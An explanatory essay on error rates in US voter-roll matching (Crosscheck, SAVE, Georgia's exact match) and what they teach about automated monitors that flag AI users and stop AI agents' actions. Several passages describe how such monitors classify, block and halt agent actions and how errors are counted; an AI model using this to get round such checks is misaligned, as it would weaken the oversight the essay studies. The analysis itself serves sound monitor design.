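# What errors in matching voter rolls teach about automated monitors of AI agents and users

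## How a flag becomes an action, on voter rolls and in AI services

A voter roll is the official list of people registered to vote in a place. Election officials in the United States use computers to compare their rolls with other records and find people who may have moved, died, registered twice or lost the right to vote. They cancel registrations partly based on the results. Companies that run AI services similarly use software to check what users write and what AI agents do. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or editing files. Based on these checks, the companies close accounts, call the police or stop the agent.

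Any such system is a monitor, which checks records or behaviour and marks, or "flags", some cases for attention. Some flags are wrong, and when officials or companies act on a wrong one, an eligible voter loses a registration or an innocent user loses an account. US states have been comparing their voter rolls with one another since about 2005, and courts and academics have counted some of the mistakes. AI companies have a much shorter history of acting on flags, so people who build or judge AI monitors can learn from the states' record.

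### Why the rolls go out of date

Americans register to vote at an address, which determines the contests on their ballot. When people move, their old entries stay on the rolls, mostly harmlessly. *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance* (Morse, Orey and Bautista, 2025) puts the number who moved in 2022 at about 28.2 million, or 8.7% of the population. Few of them tell the election office. Voters' own requests accounted for only 2.6% of removals between 2022 and 2024, and in a 2008 survey one voter in four wrongly believed that their registration would move with them. Michigan reported 8.2 million registered voters in 2022, when only 7.6 million residents were old enough to vote. About 11% of the people on its list were partway through the slow legal process of removal.

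States, counties and towns maintain the voter rolls under two federal laws. The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 (NVRA) limits how and when most states may remove voters, and the Help America Vote Act of 2002 requires each state to keep a single computerised list. The Congressional Research Service's *Voter Registration Records and List Maintenance for Federal Elections* describes the usual routine for this work, which is called list maintenance. Officials check the roll against other records, notify voters whose status seems to have changed, give them a chance to confirm or refute the change, and then correct the roll. The other records include the Postal Service's change-of-address list, driver's licence files, death records, felony records and other states' rolls. Some states also check citizenship through SAVE, a Department of Homeland Security system.

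The Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026) reports 211.1 million active registered voters in November 2024 and 21.3 million removals over the previous two years, about one for every ten active voters. The commission's *Errata Note* (2026) breaks the removals down by reason. The largest group, 33.5%, had failed to answer a notice and then missed two federal general elections. Another 30.8% had moved away and 21.6% had died. Duplicate registrations accounted for 8.1% and criminal convictions for 1.5%.

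A purge is the removal of many registrations at once by a general rule or a data match. Morse and colleagues observe that some advocacy groups use the word to equate removal with disenfranchisement, while others complain that the lists are "dirty" and that officials cancel too few registrations. Ohio announced in June 2024 that it would remove 158,857 registrations. *Measuring Mistakes*, a study that followed the state's voter file week by week for five months, estimates that between 1 and 1.5% of the people on the removal list, or roughly 1,600 to 2,400, were wrongly removed. The study counted people who returned to the roll under the same name and address, so it missed anyone wrongly removed who didn't re-register in those months.

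American voters have no universal identity number that would make their records simple to compare. The Social Security number comes closest, but the Privacy Act of 1974 forbids agencies to turn away people who decline to give it in full, and the 2002 law asks applicants for a driver's licence number first and for the last four Social Security digits only if they have no licence. In Wyoming, 66% of voters have those four digits on file. Officials who compare rolls across state lines have therefore often used name and date of birth, as the Kansas-run Interstate Voter Registration Crosscheck Program did. States also format names, addresses and dates differently. According to Morse and colleagues, comparisons made this way tend to overstate the number of duplicates and still miss some real ones.

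### What AI companies monitor

The companies monitor users' conversations, uploaded files and patterns of account use. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the company's monitoring tools, which include blocklists and classifiers (models that sort content into categories, such as "possible threat"). The consequences vary widely. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions that steer the model's reply, stopping the reply, warning the user and, in severe cases, terminating the account. OpenAI also notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

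With agents, monitors watch the actions themselves. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, can pass each action through a classifier before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a flag blocks only that action, and the agent then usually finds a safer route or asks the user for permission. After repeated blocks, the tool goes back to asking a person to approve actions. Inside OpenAI's research systems, a flag can stop a whole job. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

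### From signal to correction

Monitoring works in the same five stages on voter rolls and in AI services. A signal arrives, such as a record, a message or a command. The monitor flags some of these signals. A person or another piece of software then reviews each flag. An action may follow, and if it was a mistake, it may be corrected.

Ruth Palmer, an invented voter, has lived in the same house for thirty years. Her grown son moves to a city two counties away and files a change-of-address form for the whole household instead of just himself. This form is the signal. It has no date of birth, so the county's software matches it to Ruth's registration by surname and old address, and that match is the flag. A clerk reviews the list of flags and sees nothing on the screen to contradict the match. The county then mails Ruth a forwardable card asking her to confirm where she lives. The Postal Service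 forwards it to her son's flat, where nobody opens it.

*The Future of Voter Registration* (Kim, Meredith and colleagues) describes what happens next to a voter who does not reply. The county lists her as "inactive". She can still vote, and voting at any point in the next two federal election cycles would keep her registered. Ruth is ill one November and uninterested two years later, so she does not vote, and the county cancels her registration. She finds out the next time she goes to the polling place. She then has to register again, and in some states it is too late to do so for that election.

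The invented AI user is Owen Reyes, who plans emergency drills for a county. Over two weeks he asks a chatbot how crowds leave a fairground, how long the police take to arrive and where an attacker would be likely to stand. No single question is alarming, but OpenAI has built its safeguards to pick up patterns across long conversations, and in a service like that a classifier flags the messages as a group. A trained reviewer then reads the surrounding conversation because, according to OpenAI, automated systems may pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". Owen never mentioned his job, and the reviewer decides that he was planning an attack and closes his account. The company does not call the police, because the messages contain no date or named target. Owen appeals, attaches the drill plan and gets his account back. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* commits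 the company to reversing an action when an appeal succeeds, but says only that the company "may" notify users of its reasons, so Owen might have had to guess what to attach.

Two cases described by the MIT Election Lab show how much the later stages matter when the signal is much the same. In 2006 Kentucky compared its voter roll with those of South Carolina and Tennessee. All three states had full Social Security numbers, which most states lack and which make matching more reliable. Kentucky removed 8,105 people who appeared to have registered more recently in one of the other two states. A month later 259 of them came to vote in the primary, and a court eventually ordered the state to restore everyone it had removed. In 2008 Oregon and Washington ran a similar comparison on 5.46 million records and found 8,292 matches. They wrote to 1,312 of these people to ask whether they wanted to cancel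 their old registration, and removed 731 based on the replies. They made no changes for people who didn't reply.

With AI agents, a flag can lead to action within minutes, and the action may come before any human review. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a procedure in which the most serious flags page the safety, security and research teams, who are to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false. The agent is therefore stopped while the flag is still in doubt, whereas Ruth Palmer stayed on the voter roll for years and was removed only because she had not replied.

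### Counting the errors

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 cases, of which 20 really are what its operators want to find. The other 980 are innocent.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 18 | 2 (missed cases) | 20 |
| Innocent cases | 49 (false flags) | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of checked cases that are real, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. A missed case, or false negative, is a real case that the monitor does not flag, and this monitor has two. A false flag, or false positive, is a flag on an innocent case, and this monitor has 49.

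Two further figures describe the false flags, and people often confuse them. The false alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that the monitor flags, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 18 out of 67, or about 27%. A seller could truthfully advertise that this monitor catches 90% of real cases and flags only 5% of innocent ones, even though nearly three out of four of its flags are wrong. Anyone deciding what to do about a particular flag needs to know the precision.

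Reading published error figures requires the same care about numerators and denominators. Ohio's 1 to 1.5% is a share of the people on the removal list, which came at the end of a long process. It therefore bears on the precision of the removals and doesn't measure how many outdated entries Ohio missed. Appeal figures are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for the first half of 2026. Dividing the overturned bans by all bans would treat every user who never appealed as rightly banned.

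### Matching and anomaly detection

The operator of a monitor usually can't directly observe what they want to know, such as whether Ruth still lives in her house or what Owen means to do with the answers. The monitor has to use observable evidence instead, and there are different ways to do that.

Matching is used to determine whether two records belong to one person. It flags records that agree on chosen fields, such as name and date of birth. It can wrongly link two strangers who share those details, or miss a person whose name is spelled two ways. Even a correct match establishes only identity. The MIT Election Lab notes that people on two states' rolls at once have usually moved, and that people who deliberately vote in both are rare. AI companies use matching too. Anthropic compares hashes of uploaded images (short codes computed from the files) with a database of known child sexual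 abuse material. Such a match is much more direct evidence of wrongdoing than a shared birthday, but it doesn't establish who uploaded the image.

Anomaly detection detects unusual behaviour by comparing it with normal behaviour, so it doesn't need a second record to match against. Among other methods, Anthropic looks for spikes in an account's activity that are unusual compared with typical use. A spike might mean that someone has stolen the account, or that a student has a deadline. An abuser who keeps to ordinary hours and volumes produces no spike.

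A classifier estimates how closely a conversation or command resembles a forbidden kind, so it can give similar scores to a plan for a drill and a real plot.

Voter list maintenance also relies on inferences from behaviour, but they are weaker than those in anomaly detection in one respect, because the behaviour is not unusual. The largest group of removals is of people who didn't answer a notice and then didn't vote. The Election Assistance Commission reports that 68.9% of the 38.8 million confirmation notices states sent between the 2022 and 2024 elections were neither answered nor returned as undeliverable. Among the states that track why they send notices, 69% of the mailings were routine ones to every registered voter, so many of the people who didn't reply had given officials no reason to think they had moved.

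## Deciding what a flag is evidence of: the Interstate Crosscheck program

A flag can be good evidence for one claim and nearly worthless for another. The Interstate Voter Registration Crosscheck Program, through which Kansas and other states compared their voter rolls every year from 2006 to 2017, is a well-measured example. Researchers later obtained Iowa's flags in enough detail to count how many matches joined two records of the same person, and how many of those people had voted twice.

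### How Crosscheck worked

*Presentation by Kansas Secretary of State Kris W. Kobach* (Kobach, 2013) reports that the chief election officials of Kansas, Iowa, Missouri and Nebraska agreed in December 2005 to compare their rolls to find duplicate registrations and cases of one person voting in two states. The first comparison, in 2006, covered about 9 million records. By 2012 the program had 15 states and 45.2 million records, and a year later 22 states and 84.9 million. Joining was free. Pennsylvania signed up in 2014, when 28 states took part (PR Newswire, *Pennsylvania Enhances Voter List Accuracy with National Voter Registration Crosscheck Program*, 2014).

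Each January the member states uploaded their voter rolls to a shared server. Staff in Kansas compared the rolls and gave each state a list of its voters whose records matched one in another state. According to the MIT Election Lab, the earliest version required two records to agree on first, middle and last name and on date of birth. By 2013 the program no longer required the middle name. The lists still showed middle names, suffixes such as "Jr." and, where states had them, the last four digits of Social Security numbers. But *Questions & Answers* (2015), a comparison of matching programs by the civil rights group Advancement Project, reports that the program did not use these fields to decide what counted as a match. Two people with different Social Security numbers could therefore match. Kobach's slides give 5,033,206 "potential matches" for 2013. That total counts each pair twice, once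 for each state, so it represents about 2.5 million pairs of records.

Member states decided how to use the results and could ignore them. Kansas recommended in its guide for members that they cancel the older registration if the Social Security digits agreed and the middle names were consistent, as Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) report in *One Person, One Vote*. Many states first mailed the voter a notice asking for confirmation. Indiana told local officials to cancel registrations on the basis of names, birth date and registration date, a rule that the advocacy group Common Cause challenged in court.

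Virginia's officials received 308,579 flags in 2013 and filtered them heavily before using them, according to *Annual Report on Voter Registration List Maintenance Activities* (Palmer, Riemer and Davis, 2014). They set aside every match with Florida, Michigan, Missouri and South Dakota, over a quarter of the total, because those states had supplied no Social Security digits. About 80,000 of the flagged records agreed with another state's record on those digits as well as on name and birth date, and by late December local registrars had cancelled 41,637 registrations. Many of the other 74% of the flags had no digits to compare, so nobody knew whether they were false.

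Crosscheck ended because of poor security, although some states were already dissatisfied with its matching. Oregon left by 2014 because it found the data unreliable. In 2017 public records requests revealed that the program kept its files on an insecure server, and the personal details of 945 voters became public. KCUR (2018) reported that Kansas did not collect the rolls as usual in January 2018 because other states wanted the security problems fixed first. A year later the state's elections director told legislators that nobody had used the system since 2017 and that his office had decided not to spend $20,000 on security upgrades, according to KMAN (2019). HPPR's *Kansas Voter Tracking System Championed By Former SOS Kris Kobach Is 'Dead'* (2019) reported that Kansas settled a lawsuit over the exposed data in December 2019 and that the legal director of the civil liberties group that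 brought the suit called the program "dead".

### Why strangers share a name and a birth date

Names are less distinctive than they seem. *Pence's voter fraud commission will almost certainly 'find' thousands of duplicate registrations* (Pettigrew and Komisarchik, 2017) reports that, in a national file of more than 150 million registered voters, 4,333 combinations of first and last name were each shared by at least 1,000 people. In groups that large, some people will also share a date of birth.

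Suppose 300 voters have the same name and birth year. They form 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 possible pairs. If birthdays fall evenly through the year, each pair has a 1 in 365 chance of sharing a birthday, so the expected number of matching pairs is 44,850 / 365, or about 123. More than half of the 300 voters would match at least one of the others, even though they are all different people.

Birthdays don't in fact fall evenly, so the general formula allows each day its own probability:

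expected chance pairs = n(n − 1)/2 × Σ p²

Here n is the number of voters with the same name and birth year, and p is the probability that such a voter has a particular birthday. The chance that both members of a pair have that birthday is p × p, and Σ adds this up over every day of the year. If birthdays were spread evenly, the sum would be 365 × (1/365)², or 1/365. Any unevenness makes it larger. Goel and colleagues found that American voters were more likely to have autumn and weekday birthdays, that women called June were often born in June, and that women called Josefina were often born on 19 March, their name day. If a tenth of 300 Josefinas had that birthday and the rest were spread evenly over the year, the expected number of chance pairs would rise from 123 to about 548.

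The number of chance pairs also grows roughly with the square of the group's size. Doubling the 300 voters to 600 gives about 492 pairs instead of 123. Between 2012 and 2013, the number of records in Crosscheck grew by a factor of 1.9 and the number of matches by a factor of 3.6. Chance does not account for all of the growth in matches, because each new member state also added people who really had moved to or from another member state.

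### Estimating double votes across the country

If chance produces a predictable number of matches, any matches beyond that number may be double votes. Michael McDonald and Justin Levitt applied this idea to New Jersey's 2004 election in *Seeing Double Voting* (2008). They found 884 pairs of vote records with the same first name, last name and date of birth. After simulating how many such pairs chance would produce, they estimated that 300 to 500 people had voted twice.

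The simulation drew each voter's birth year at random from the ages of voters in general, even though names go in and out of fashion. If 3,000 voters with the same name were spread evenly over 60 birth years, there would be 50 in each year, and about 200 pairs would share a birth date by chance. If parents used the name for only ten years, there would be 300 voters in each of those years and about 1,230 such pairs. A model that assumes an even spread would count the roughly 1,000 extra pairs as double votes.

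Goel and colleagues avoided this by grouping voters by first name, last name and birth year, and by estimating a separate pattern of birthdays for each first name. They applied McDonald and Levitt's method to their national data and got about 200,000 double votes, compared with 21,724 from their own method. Most of the difference came from changes in the popularity of first names over the years, and the rest from the uneven spread of birthdays within a year.

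For each group, their estimate of the number of double votes, k, is:

k = (m − c) / (1 − Σp²)

Here m is the number of matching pairs in the data and c is the number expected by chance, from the earlier formula. The divisor is a small correction, because a pair that comes from a double vote cannot also be a chance pair. If the 300 voters in the earlier example produced 130 matching pairs instead of 123, the estimate would be about seven double votes. The method doesn't identify which pairs those are, so even an accurate total is useless for deciding whether to accuse anyone.

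The raw data also needed cleaning. The national file held 126.4 million vote records from 2012, with about three million matching pairs. But 14% of the records gave a birthday on the first of a month, which is implausibly many. Election officials sometimes enter such a date when they don't know the real one. Goel and colleagues left out the records with those birthdays and seven states with poor data. That removed 18% of the vote records and about three-quarters of the matching pairs, leaving 763,133 pairs. Their estimate of 21,724 double votes is about one for every 35 of these pairs. Scaled up to everyone who voted, the estimate is roughly one double vote per 4,000 voters.

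Even that estimate may be too high, because the records of who voted contain mistakes. Charles Jeter, a North Carolina legislator, appeared to have voted in two states in 2004 because his mother, voting in South Carolina, had signed the poll book beside his old registration there. Goel and colleagues estimate that about 1.6 million people who voted in 2012 had an unused registration in another state. If clerks had wrongly marked 1.3% of those registrations as used, that alone would have produced about 20,800 apparent double votes, nearly the whole estimate.

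Nobody knows the real error rate nationwide. To get some idea of it, Goel and colleagues compared the paper poll books from 47 Philadelphia precincts with the electronic records. About 1% of the registrations with no vote in the poll books had a vote in the electronic records. At that rate the national estimate would fall to about 10,000, though Philadelphia may not be typical. In its 2014 guide for Crosscheck members, which Advancement Project quotes, Kansas acknowledged that a significant number of "apparent double votes are false positives", and mentioned voters who sign on the wrong line and clerks who scan the wrong barcode.

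### What the Iowa flags showed

The national file didn't include the last four digits of voters' Social Security numbers, so Goel and colleagues asked every state in the 2012 Crosscheck for its list of matches. Only Iowa could supply one in a usable form. It contained 100,140 pairs, each matching an Iowa registration with one in another state. Iowa removed the digits but indicated whether each state had them and whether they agreed. Two strangers with the same name and birth date have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing the same four digits, so agreement is very strong evidence that both records belong to one person. If the digits disagree, the records belong to two people unless there was a typing error.

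Both states had the digits for 34,900 of the pairs. Goel and colleagues then checked which of these registrations were used to vote in 2012.

| Registration used to vote in 2012 | Digits agree (one person) | Digits differ (two people) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | 1,476 | 1,483 |
| Only the older one | 2,542 | 1,678 | 4,220 |
| Only the newer one, or date unknown | 9,430 | 2,581 | 12,011 |
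| Neither | 14,008 | 3,178 | 17,186 |
| Total | 25,987 | 8,913 | 34,900 |

The flag was fairly good evidence that one person was registered twice. It was correct for 25,987 of the 34,900 pairs, or about three-quarters, and for about 70% of pairs in 2014.

A Crosscheck flag was almost always wrong as evidence of double voting. Only 7 of the 34,900 pairs look like one person voting twice, about one in 5,000, and clerical errors could account for some of those. In Kobach's 2013 slides, a page headed "Success in Kansas" listed 14 double votes from two elections that the state had referred for prosecution. The same slides gave 120,010 as the number of matches for Kansas in that year's comparison.

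Cancelling the older registration also assumes that the voter no longer uses it. That was often false even when both records belonged to one person. Among the people in the table who were registered twice and voted once, about one in five voted with the older registration. Someone might register in Iowa, move to Illinois and register there, then move back to Iowa and vote under the original registration. The earlier registration date also doesn't reliably show which registration is out of use, because some states list the date a voter first registered and others list the date the record last changed.

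If officials had cancelled the older registration of everyone in the table who was registered twice, they would have impeded 2,542 apparently legitimate votes to prevent 7 double votes, or more than 300 for each double vote prevented. This assumes that officials had first used the Social Security digits to screen out matches between different people. Without that check, they would have cancelled those people's registrations too, and impeded about 800 legitimate votes for each double vote prevented.

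The exact ratio of legitimate votes impeded to double votes prevented is uncertain, because it is based on so few double votes. The 2014 data give about 220 to one. Double voting may also have been unusually rare among the pairs with known digits. Goel and colleagues considered that it might really be five to ten times as common, in which case the ratio would still be between 36 and 73 to one.

Officials could not have run the Social Security check on most of Iowa's flags, because in 65,240 of the 100,140 pairs (65%), at least one of the two states had no digits on file. Even an official who knew that about three-quarters of the checkable flags were right could not have told whether a particular uncheckable flag was right. That share also might not hold for the uncheckable pairs, since they came disproportionately from states that supplied no digits.

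### Where the 99% figure came from

In the Iowa data, the digits differed in about 26% of the pairs that could be checked. This contradicts the widely known claim that Crosscheck was wrong more than 99% of the time, if the claim is that the two records belonged to different people. Election Law Blog's *This anti-voter fraud program gets it wrong over 99 percent of the time* repeats a news headline, and The Daily Beast's *Lawsuit* called the program's software "99% inaccurate". Pettigrew and Komisarchik similarly wrote that at least 199 of every 200 registrations flagged by Crosscheck's method were "false matches".

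The 99.5% figure in the research describes only a small part of the flags. Both registrations had been used to vote in only 1,483 of the 34,900 pairs, or about 4%. Of those, 1,476 (99.5%) belonged to two different people.

The percentage is so much higher in this group because of how the group was selected. When the two records belonged to strangers, both people voted about 17% of the time, as one would expect of two ordinary voters. When the records belonged to one person, that person voted under both about 0.03% of the time. Looking only at pairs with two votes therefore removes almost every true duplicate but keeps about a sixth of the pairs of strangers. This means a second vote makes a match much more likely to be a coincidence, although an investigator might reasonably think it makes the match more suspicious.

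The article quoted by Election Law Blog also cited a ratio from an earlier version of the Goel study, of about 200 legitimate votes impeded for every double vote prevented. This ratio measures the harm done by a cancellation policy, not the share of matches that joined two strangers, though it too is easily turned into "wrong 99% of the time". The text of the Daily Beast article was closer to the evidence than its headline, stating that more than 99% of the voter fraud identified by the program was false.

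### Writing down the claim

Before acting on a flag, people should write down the exact claim the action depends on and find out how often that claim is true of such flags. "These two registrations belong to one person" and "this person cast two ballots in November 2012" are specific enough to test, but "the match is accurate" is too vague.

An action may depend on several claims. To cancel a registration in Iowa because of a Crosscheck match, an official needs to know that both records belong to one person and that this person now lives and votes in the other state. To refer the case to a prosecutor, the official needs evidence that the same person cast both votes, which means checking poll book signatures as well as the electronic record. Writing to ask the voter about the match requires much less evidence. How sure the official should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

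The written claim should also specify which flags it covers. For example, it could say that both registrations belonged to one person in three-quarters of the pairs where both states had Social Security digits. If it says only "three-quarters accurate," readers may apply that figure to the pairs without digits, or to the pairs with two votes, where it is badly wrong. Flags that nobody can check should go in a separate category, because counting them as right or wrong would distort the error rate.

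The same discipline seems useful for AI monitors, although this is an inference and Crosscheck's percentages don't apply to them. If a classifier flagged the conversation of Owen Reyes, the invented emergency planner, the flag might be good evidence that he was discussing how an attack would unfold. But closing his account for planning violence depends on the claim that he intended to carry out an attack, and calling the police depends on the claim that somebody is in imminent danger. If the company had tested its classifier only on conversations labelled by subject, it would know how often the classifier was right about the subject, but not how often a flag was wrong as evidence of intent or imminent danger.

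It also helps to name a flag after what the software observed. Goel and colleagues think public reports have encouraged people to confuse matching records, duplicate registrations and double votes. They cite a survey in which about a quarter of Americans said people vote more than once at least occasionally. Crosscheck labelled records with the same first name, last name and date of birth "potential duplicate voters" in its 2012 figures and "potential duplicate registrants" in its 2013 figures.

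## Choosing the source data and the matching rule

Better identifiers, such as the last four Social Security digits, would have removed many of Crosscheck's errors. A citizenship check can also fail because the software finds the right person's record but the record is years out of date, and a better matching rule doesn't fix that. *The ‘SAVE’ Tool Could Disenfranchise U.S. Citizens* (Swift and Huang, 2025), a paper for the advocacy group Protect Democracy, treats mismatches and outdated records as separate problems.

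### What SAVE was built for

SAVE, a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) system, began in 1987 to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *What Is the SAVE System?*. To search it, an official needed a number DHS had assigned to the person, such as an alien registration number. Immigrants applying for benefits could usually copy theirs from their papers. Voter registration forms don't ask for one, and most people born in the United States have never had one. Officials also had to pay for searches and run them one at a time. ProPublica reported that at the start of 2025, only ten states had agreements to check voters this way.

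In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give states free access to federal citizenship data. Two months later the department launched an overhauled SAVE that drew on Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and accepted Social Security numbers in place of immigration numbers. States could upload their whole voter rolls at once. "We tested it and deployed it to our users in two weeks," said David Jennings, a senior official at the DHS agency that runs SAVE, in a recording obtained by reporters for The Texas Tribune (2026). His superior, Brian Broderick, denied that the work had been reckless or untested. By September Texas had uploaded more than 18 million registrations.

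### How a search goes wrong

Suppose a voter named Marta Silva moved from Brazil to Texas in 2010 with permission to work and got a Social Security number that year. She became a citizen in 2019 and registered to vote the same week. *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) describes the search her registration would go through.

Texas uploads Marta's name, date of birth and Social Security number. SAVE first sends them to the Social Security Administration, which checks each one against its master file. The file also holds a citizenship code, "A" for a US citizen or "B" for a legal alien who may work. If a voter's code is "A", the search ends and the state receives the answer "U.S. Citizen". Marta's name, birth date and number all match, but her code is still the "B" from 2010.

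SAVE then needs Marta's immigration number. If Texas supplied it, or the Social Security file contains it, SAVE searches 16 more federal systems. According to the government's brief to the Supreme Court, *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (Sauer, 2026), an analyst reviews any case that is still unconfirmed, using paper records if necessary. These checks could well find Marta's naturalization record. But if neither source provides the number, the automated search stops, and Texas is told to resubmit the case with the number, which it probably doesn't have, or to ask Marta for proof. DHS may hold the file that proves her citizenship and never open it. The Texas Tribune found that a DHS employee had told Missouri officials that some of the most accurate citizenship information was in the department's own records, which SAVE could not search without an immigration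 number.

Marta's code is old because nobody had a reason to update it. The Social Security Administration issues numbers to track earnings and pay benefits. People who naturalize don't have to tell it until they want a replacement card or claim a benefit, which may be decades later. An outdated code does little harm before then, so people rarely notice it. Swift and Huang cite official figures of more than 7.9 million naturalizations in the past decade. Nobody has published how many of them still have an old code, but DHS knew of the problem. Its internal privacy reviews from July and September 2025 warned that "shortfalls in data accuracy" could produce incomplete or false results.

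A stricter matching rule would not help Marta, because it would link her to the same record. Fresher data can help. A Missouri official asked why SAVE had identified a voter as a noncitizen in October 2025 and as a citizen some weeks later. DHS replied that it had gained access to passport records between the two searches. The Texas Tribune found that DHS had corrected results it had sent to at least five states.

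Passport records can't confirm the citizenship of people who have never applied for a passport, and DHS files can be out of date. Swift and Huang quote a 2017 audit by North Carolina's election board, which found that the older version of SAVE was not always updated promptly. The audit also warned that people who became citizens through their parents might appear as noncitizens. These people may never have filed an application of their own that would update a record.

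SAVE can make the same mistake as Crosscheck because it accepts the last four digits of a Social Security number. Two former Social Security officials told ProPublica that searches on partial numbers would be less accurate because so many people share names. The loss of accuracy depends on which other fields must match. If the software also requires the full date of birth to match, a voter who shares a name and birth date with 20 strangers has about a 0.2% chance (20 in 10,000) of sharing the last four digits with one of them. For most voters, an outdated record is probably a greater risk than this kind of false match.

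### The case for SAVE

Officials who defend SAVE point to how many people it clears. Texas's elections director, Christina Adkins, told county officials in June 2025 that SAVE had "really accurate data" and had confirmed the citizenship of "a ton" of naturalized voters, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported. Those voters never had to look for their certificates. According to a government document obtained by the American Civil Liberties Union and described by ProPublica, for every million voters checked up to late August 2025, SAVE identified about 963,000 as citizens, 5,000 as dead and 400 as noncitizens. It could not find the other 31,000 or needed more information about them.

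Sauer, the government's lawyer, fairly argues that the old SAVE would have left far more citizens unconfirmed and that no court has found the new version less accurate. But a more accurate system can still wrong more people if officials use it far more often. If the old system failed to confirm 5% of 1,000 citizens, 50 people would face questions. If the new system failed to confirm only 0.1% of a million citizens, 1,000 people would. According to government totals reported in NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026), the new version has verified more than 65 million voters across 26 states and flagged 28,635 people as potential noncitizens. News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters, report finds 1 in 5* (2026) covers an examination that found 22% of flagged people were citizens.

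The government also says that states, not SAVE, decide what happens to a voter. Its standard agreement requires states to seek further verification when SAVE doesn't confirm citizenship, and to provide notice and a hearing or other due process before removing anyone. Broderick said that if DHS cannot verify a voter, "now it's up to you to determine" whether the person belongs on the roll. Sauer adds that SAVE never returns a definitive result that someone is not a citizen.

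That last claim is hard to reconcile with how the system works. SAVE can return the result "Lawful Permanent Resident", which is a category of noncitizen. Broderick has also said that voters whom SAVE flags as noncitizens are referred to DHS for possible criminal investigation. And states don't always do the further checking. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that hundreds of flagged Texans had registered through the state's driver's licence agency, which requires proof of citizenship and keeps copies, but that the state sent the flags to counties without consulting those files.

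The two positions are compatible if officials use SAVE to clear people, not to catch them. A December 2026 report, covered by Nissenbaum (2026) in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, similarly called the system flawed but valuable as an initial screen.

### What the courts have decided

The League of Women Voters, a civic group, sued over the overhaul in September 2025. On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled that the overhaul violated the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the law on how agencies make decisions, and set it aside. By 25 June DHS had switched off bulk uploads and searches by Social Security number, according to the League's *Plaintiffs’ Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Stay Pending Appeal* (2026). In July a federal court in Florida ordered DHS to honour an earlier settlement with Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio, so only those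 four states regained some of the features.

An appeals court voted two to one against suspending Sooknanan's ruling, but the Supreme Court suspended it on 25 September, with three justices dissenting. The majority reasoned that the ruling kept the government from helping states with inquiries about individual voters, which federal law allows even in the last 90 days before an election. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the majority had not considered the harm to naturalized citizens whose registrations states might cancel. Election experts expected little immediate effect on the November midterms, according to News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026).

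States may therefore use the new SAVE for now. The Supreme Court's docket for *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) shows that the suspension lasts until the appeal and any later request for Supreme Court review are over. The order doesn't finally settle whether the overhaul was lawful.

These rulings leave open whether the data is accurate enough for checking voters. The Privacy Act requires agencies to keep records accurate enough to be fair to the people in them, and the plaintiffs argued that SAVE broke this rule. Sooknanan called the citizenship data unreliable but did not decide that claim, because the other claims were enough to settle the case. She relied instead on a rule that an agency may generally share a record without consent only for a use compatible with the reason it collected the record. She found that checking voters was not compatible with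 administering Social Security. This privacy rule also bears on accuracy, because an agency tends to maintain the fields its own work depends on.

### Texas in 2019

Texas had made the same mistake six years earlier with its own data. Legal immigrants in the state can get a driver's licence by showing a green card or visa. The licence lasts for years, and holders don't have to tell the licence agency when they become citizens. In January 2019 the secretary of state's office compared the agency's records with the voter roll. It announced that about 95,000 registered voters had at some point shown the agency documents identifying them as noncitizens, and that about 58,000 of them had voted in at least one election since 1996.

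The announcement presented old information as current. Within days the state told counties to disregard about 25,000 of the names because those people had already proved their citizenship, many of them while registering at a licence office. By then, some counties had written to voters demanding proof. Civil rights groups sued, and in April 2019 Texas agreed to abandon the list and pay $450,000 in legal costs. Nobody established how many of the other 70,000 or so were citizens. According to the Texas Tribune, the method misidentified thousands.

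Under the settlement, the state could still use licence records, but only to flag people who had shown noncitizen documents *after* registering to vote. Someone who showed a green card in 2014 and registered in 2018 may have naturalized in between, whereas someone who registered first and showed a green card later was almost certainly not a citizen when registering. Comparing the dates doesn't update the old record, but it keeps officials from treating it as evidence that someone was still a noncitizen when they registered.

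Licence records caused the errors in 2019, yet in 2025 the same agency's files could have corrected some of SAVE's mistakes. Old proof of citizenship is usually still reliable because few people ever lose their citizenship, but many noncitizens naturalize, so proof that someone was a noncitizen becomes weaker evidence of their current status each year. This also explains why SAVE can be good at confirming citizens and much worse at identifying noncitizens, even when both results come from the same field in the same file.

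### Georgia's exact match

Crosscheck's rule was too loose and matched records that belonged to different people, while Georgia's "exact match" policy was too strict and failed to match people with their own records. Georgia compared each voter registration application with files at its driver's licence agency or the Social Security Administration, and required the name, birth date and identifying number to agree. A missing hyphen, a married name or a clerk's typing error could make the comparison fail.

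A strict matching rule would have been the cautious choice for Crosscheck, which flagged voters when their records matched and left them alone when they didn't. Georgia flagged voters when their records failed to match, so a stricter rule put more eligible people on hold. SAVE has the same problem when it cannot find a voter in the Social Security file and the state asks the voter for documents. Choosing a matching rule therefore starts with working out whether a match or a failure to match will harm someone.

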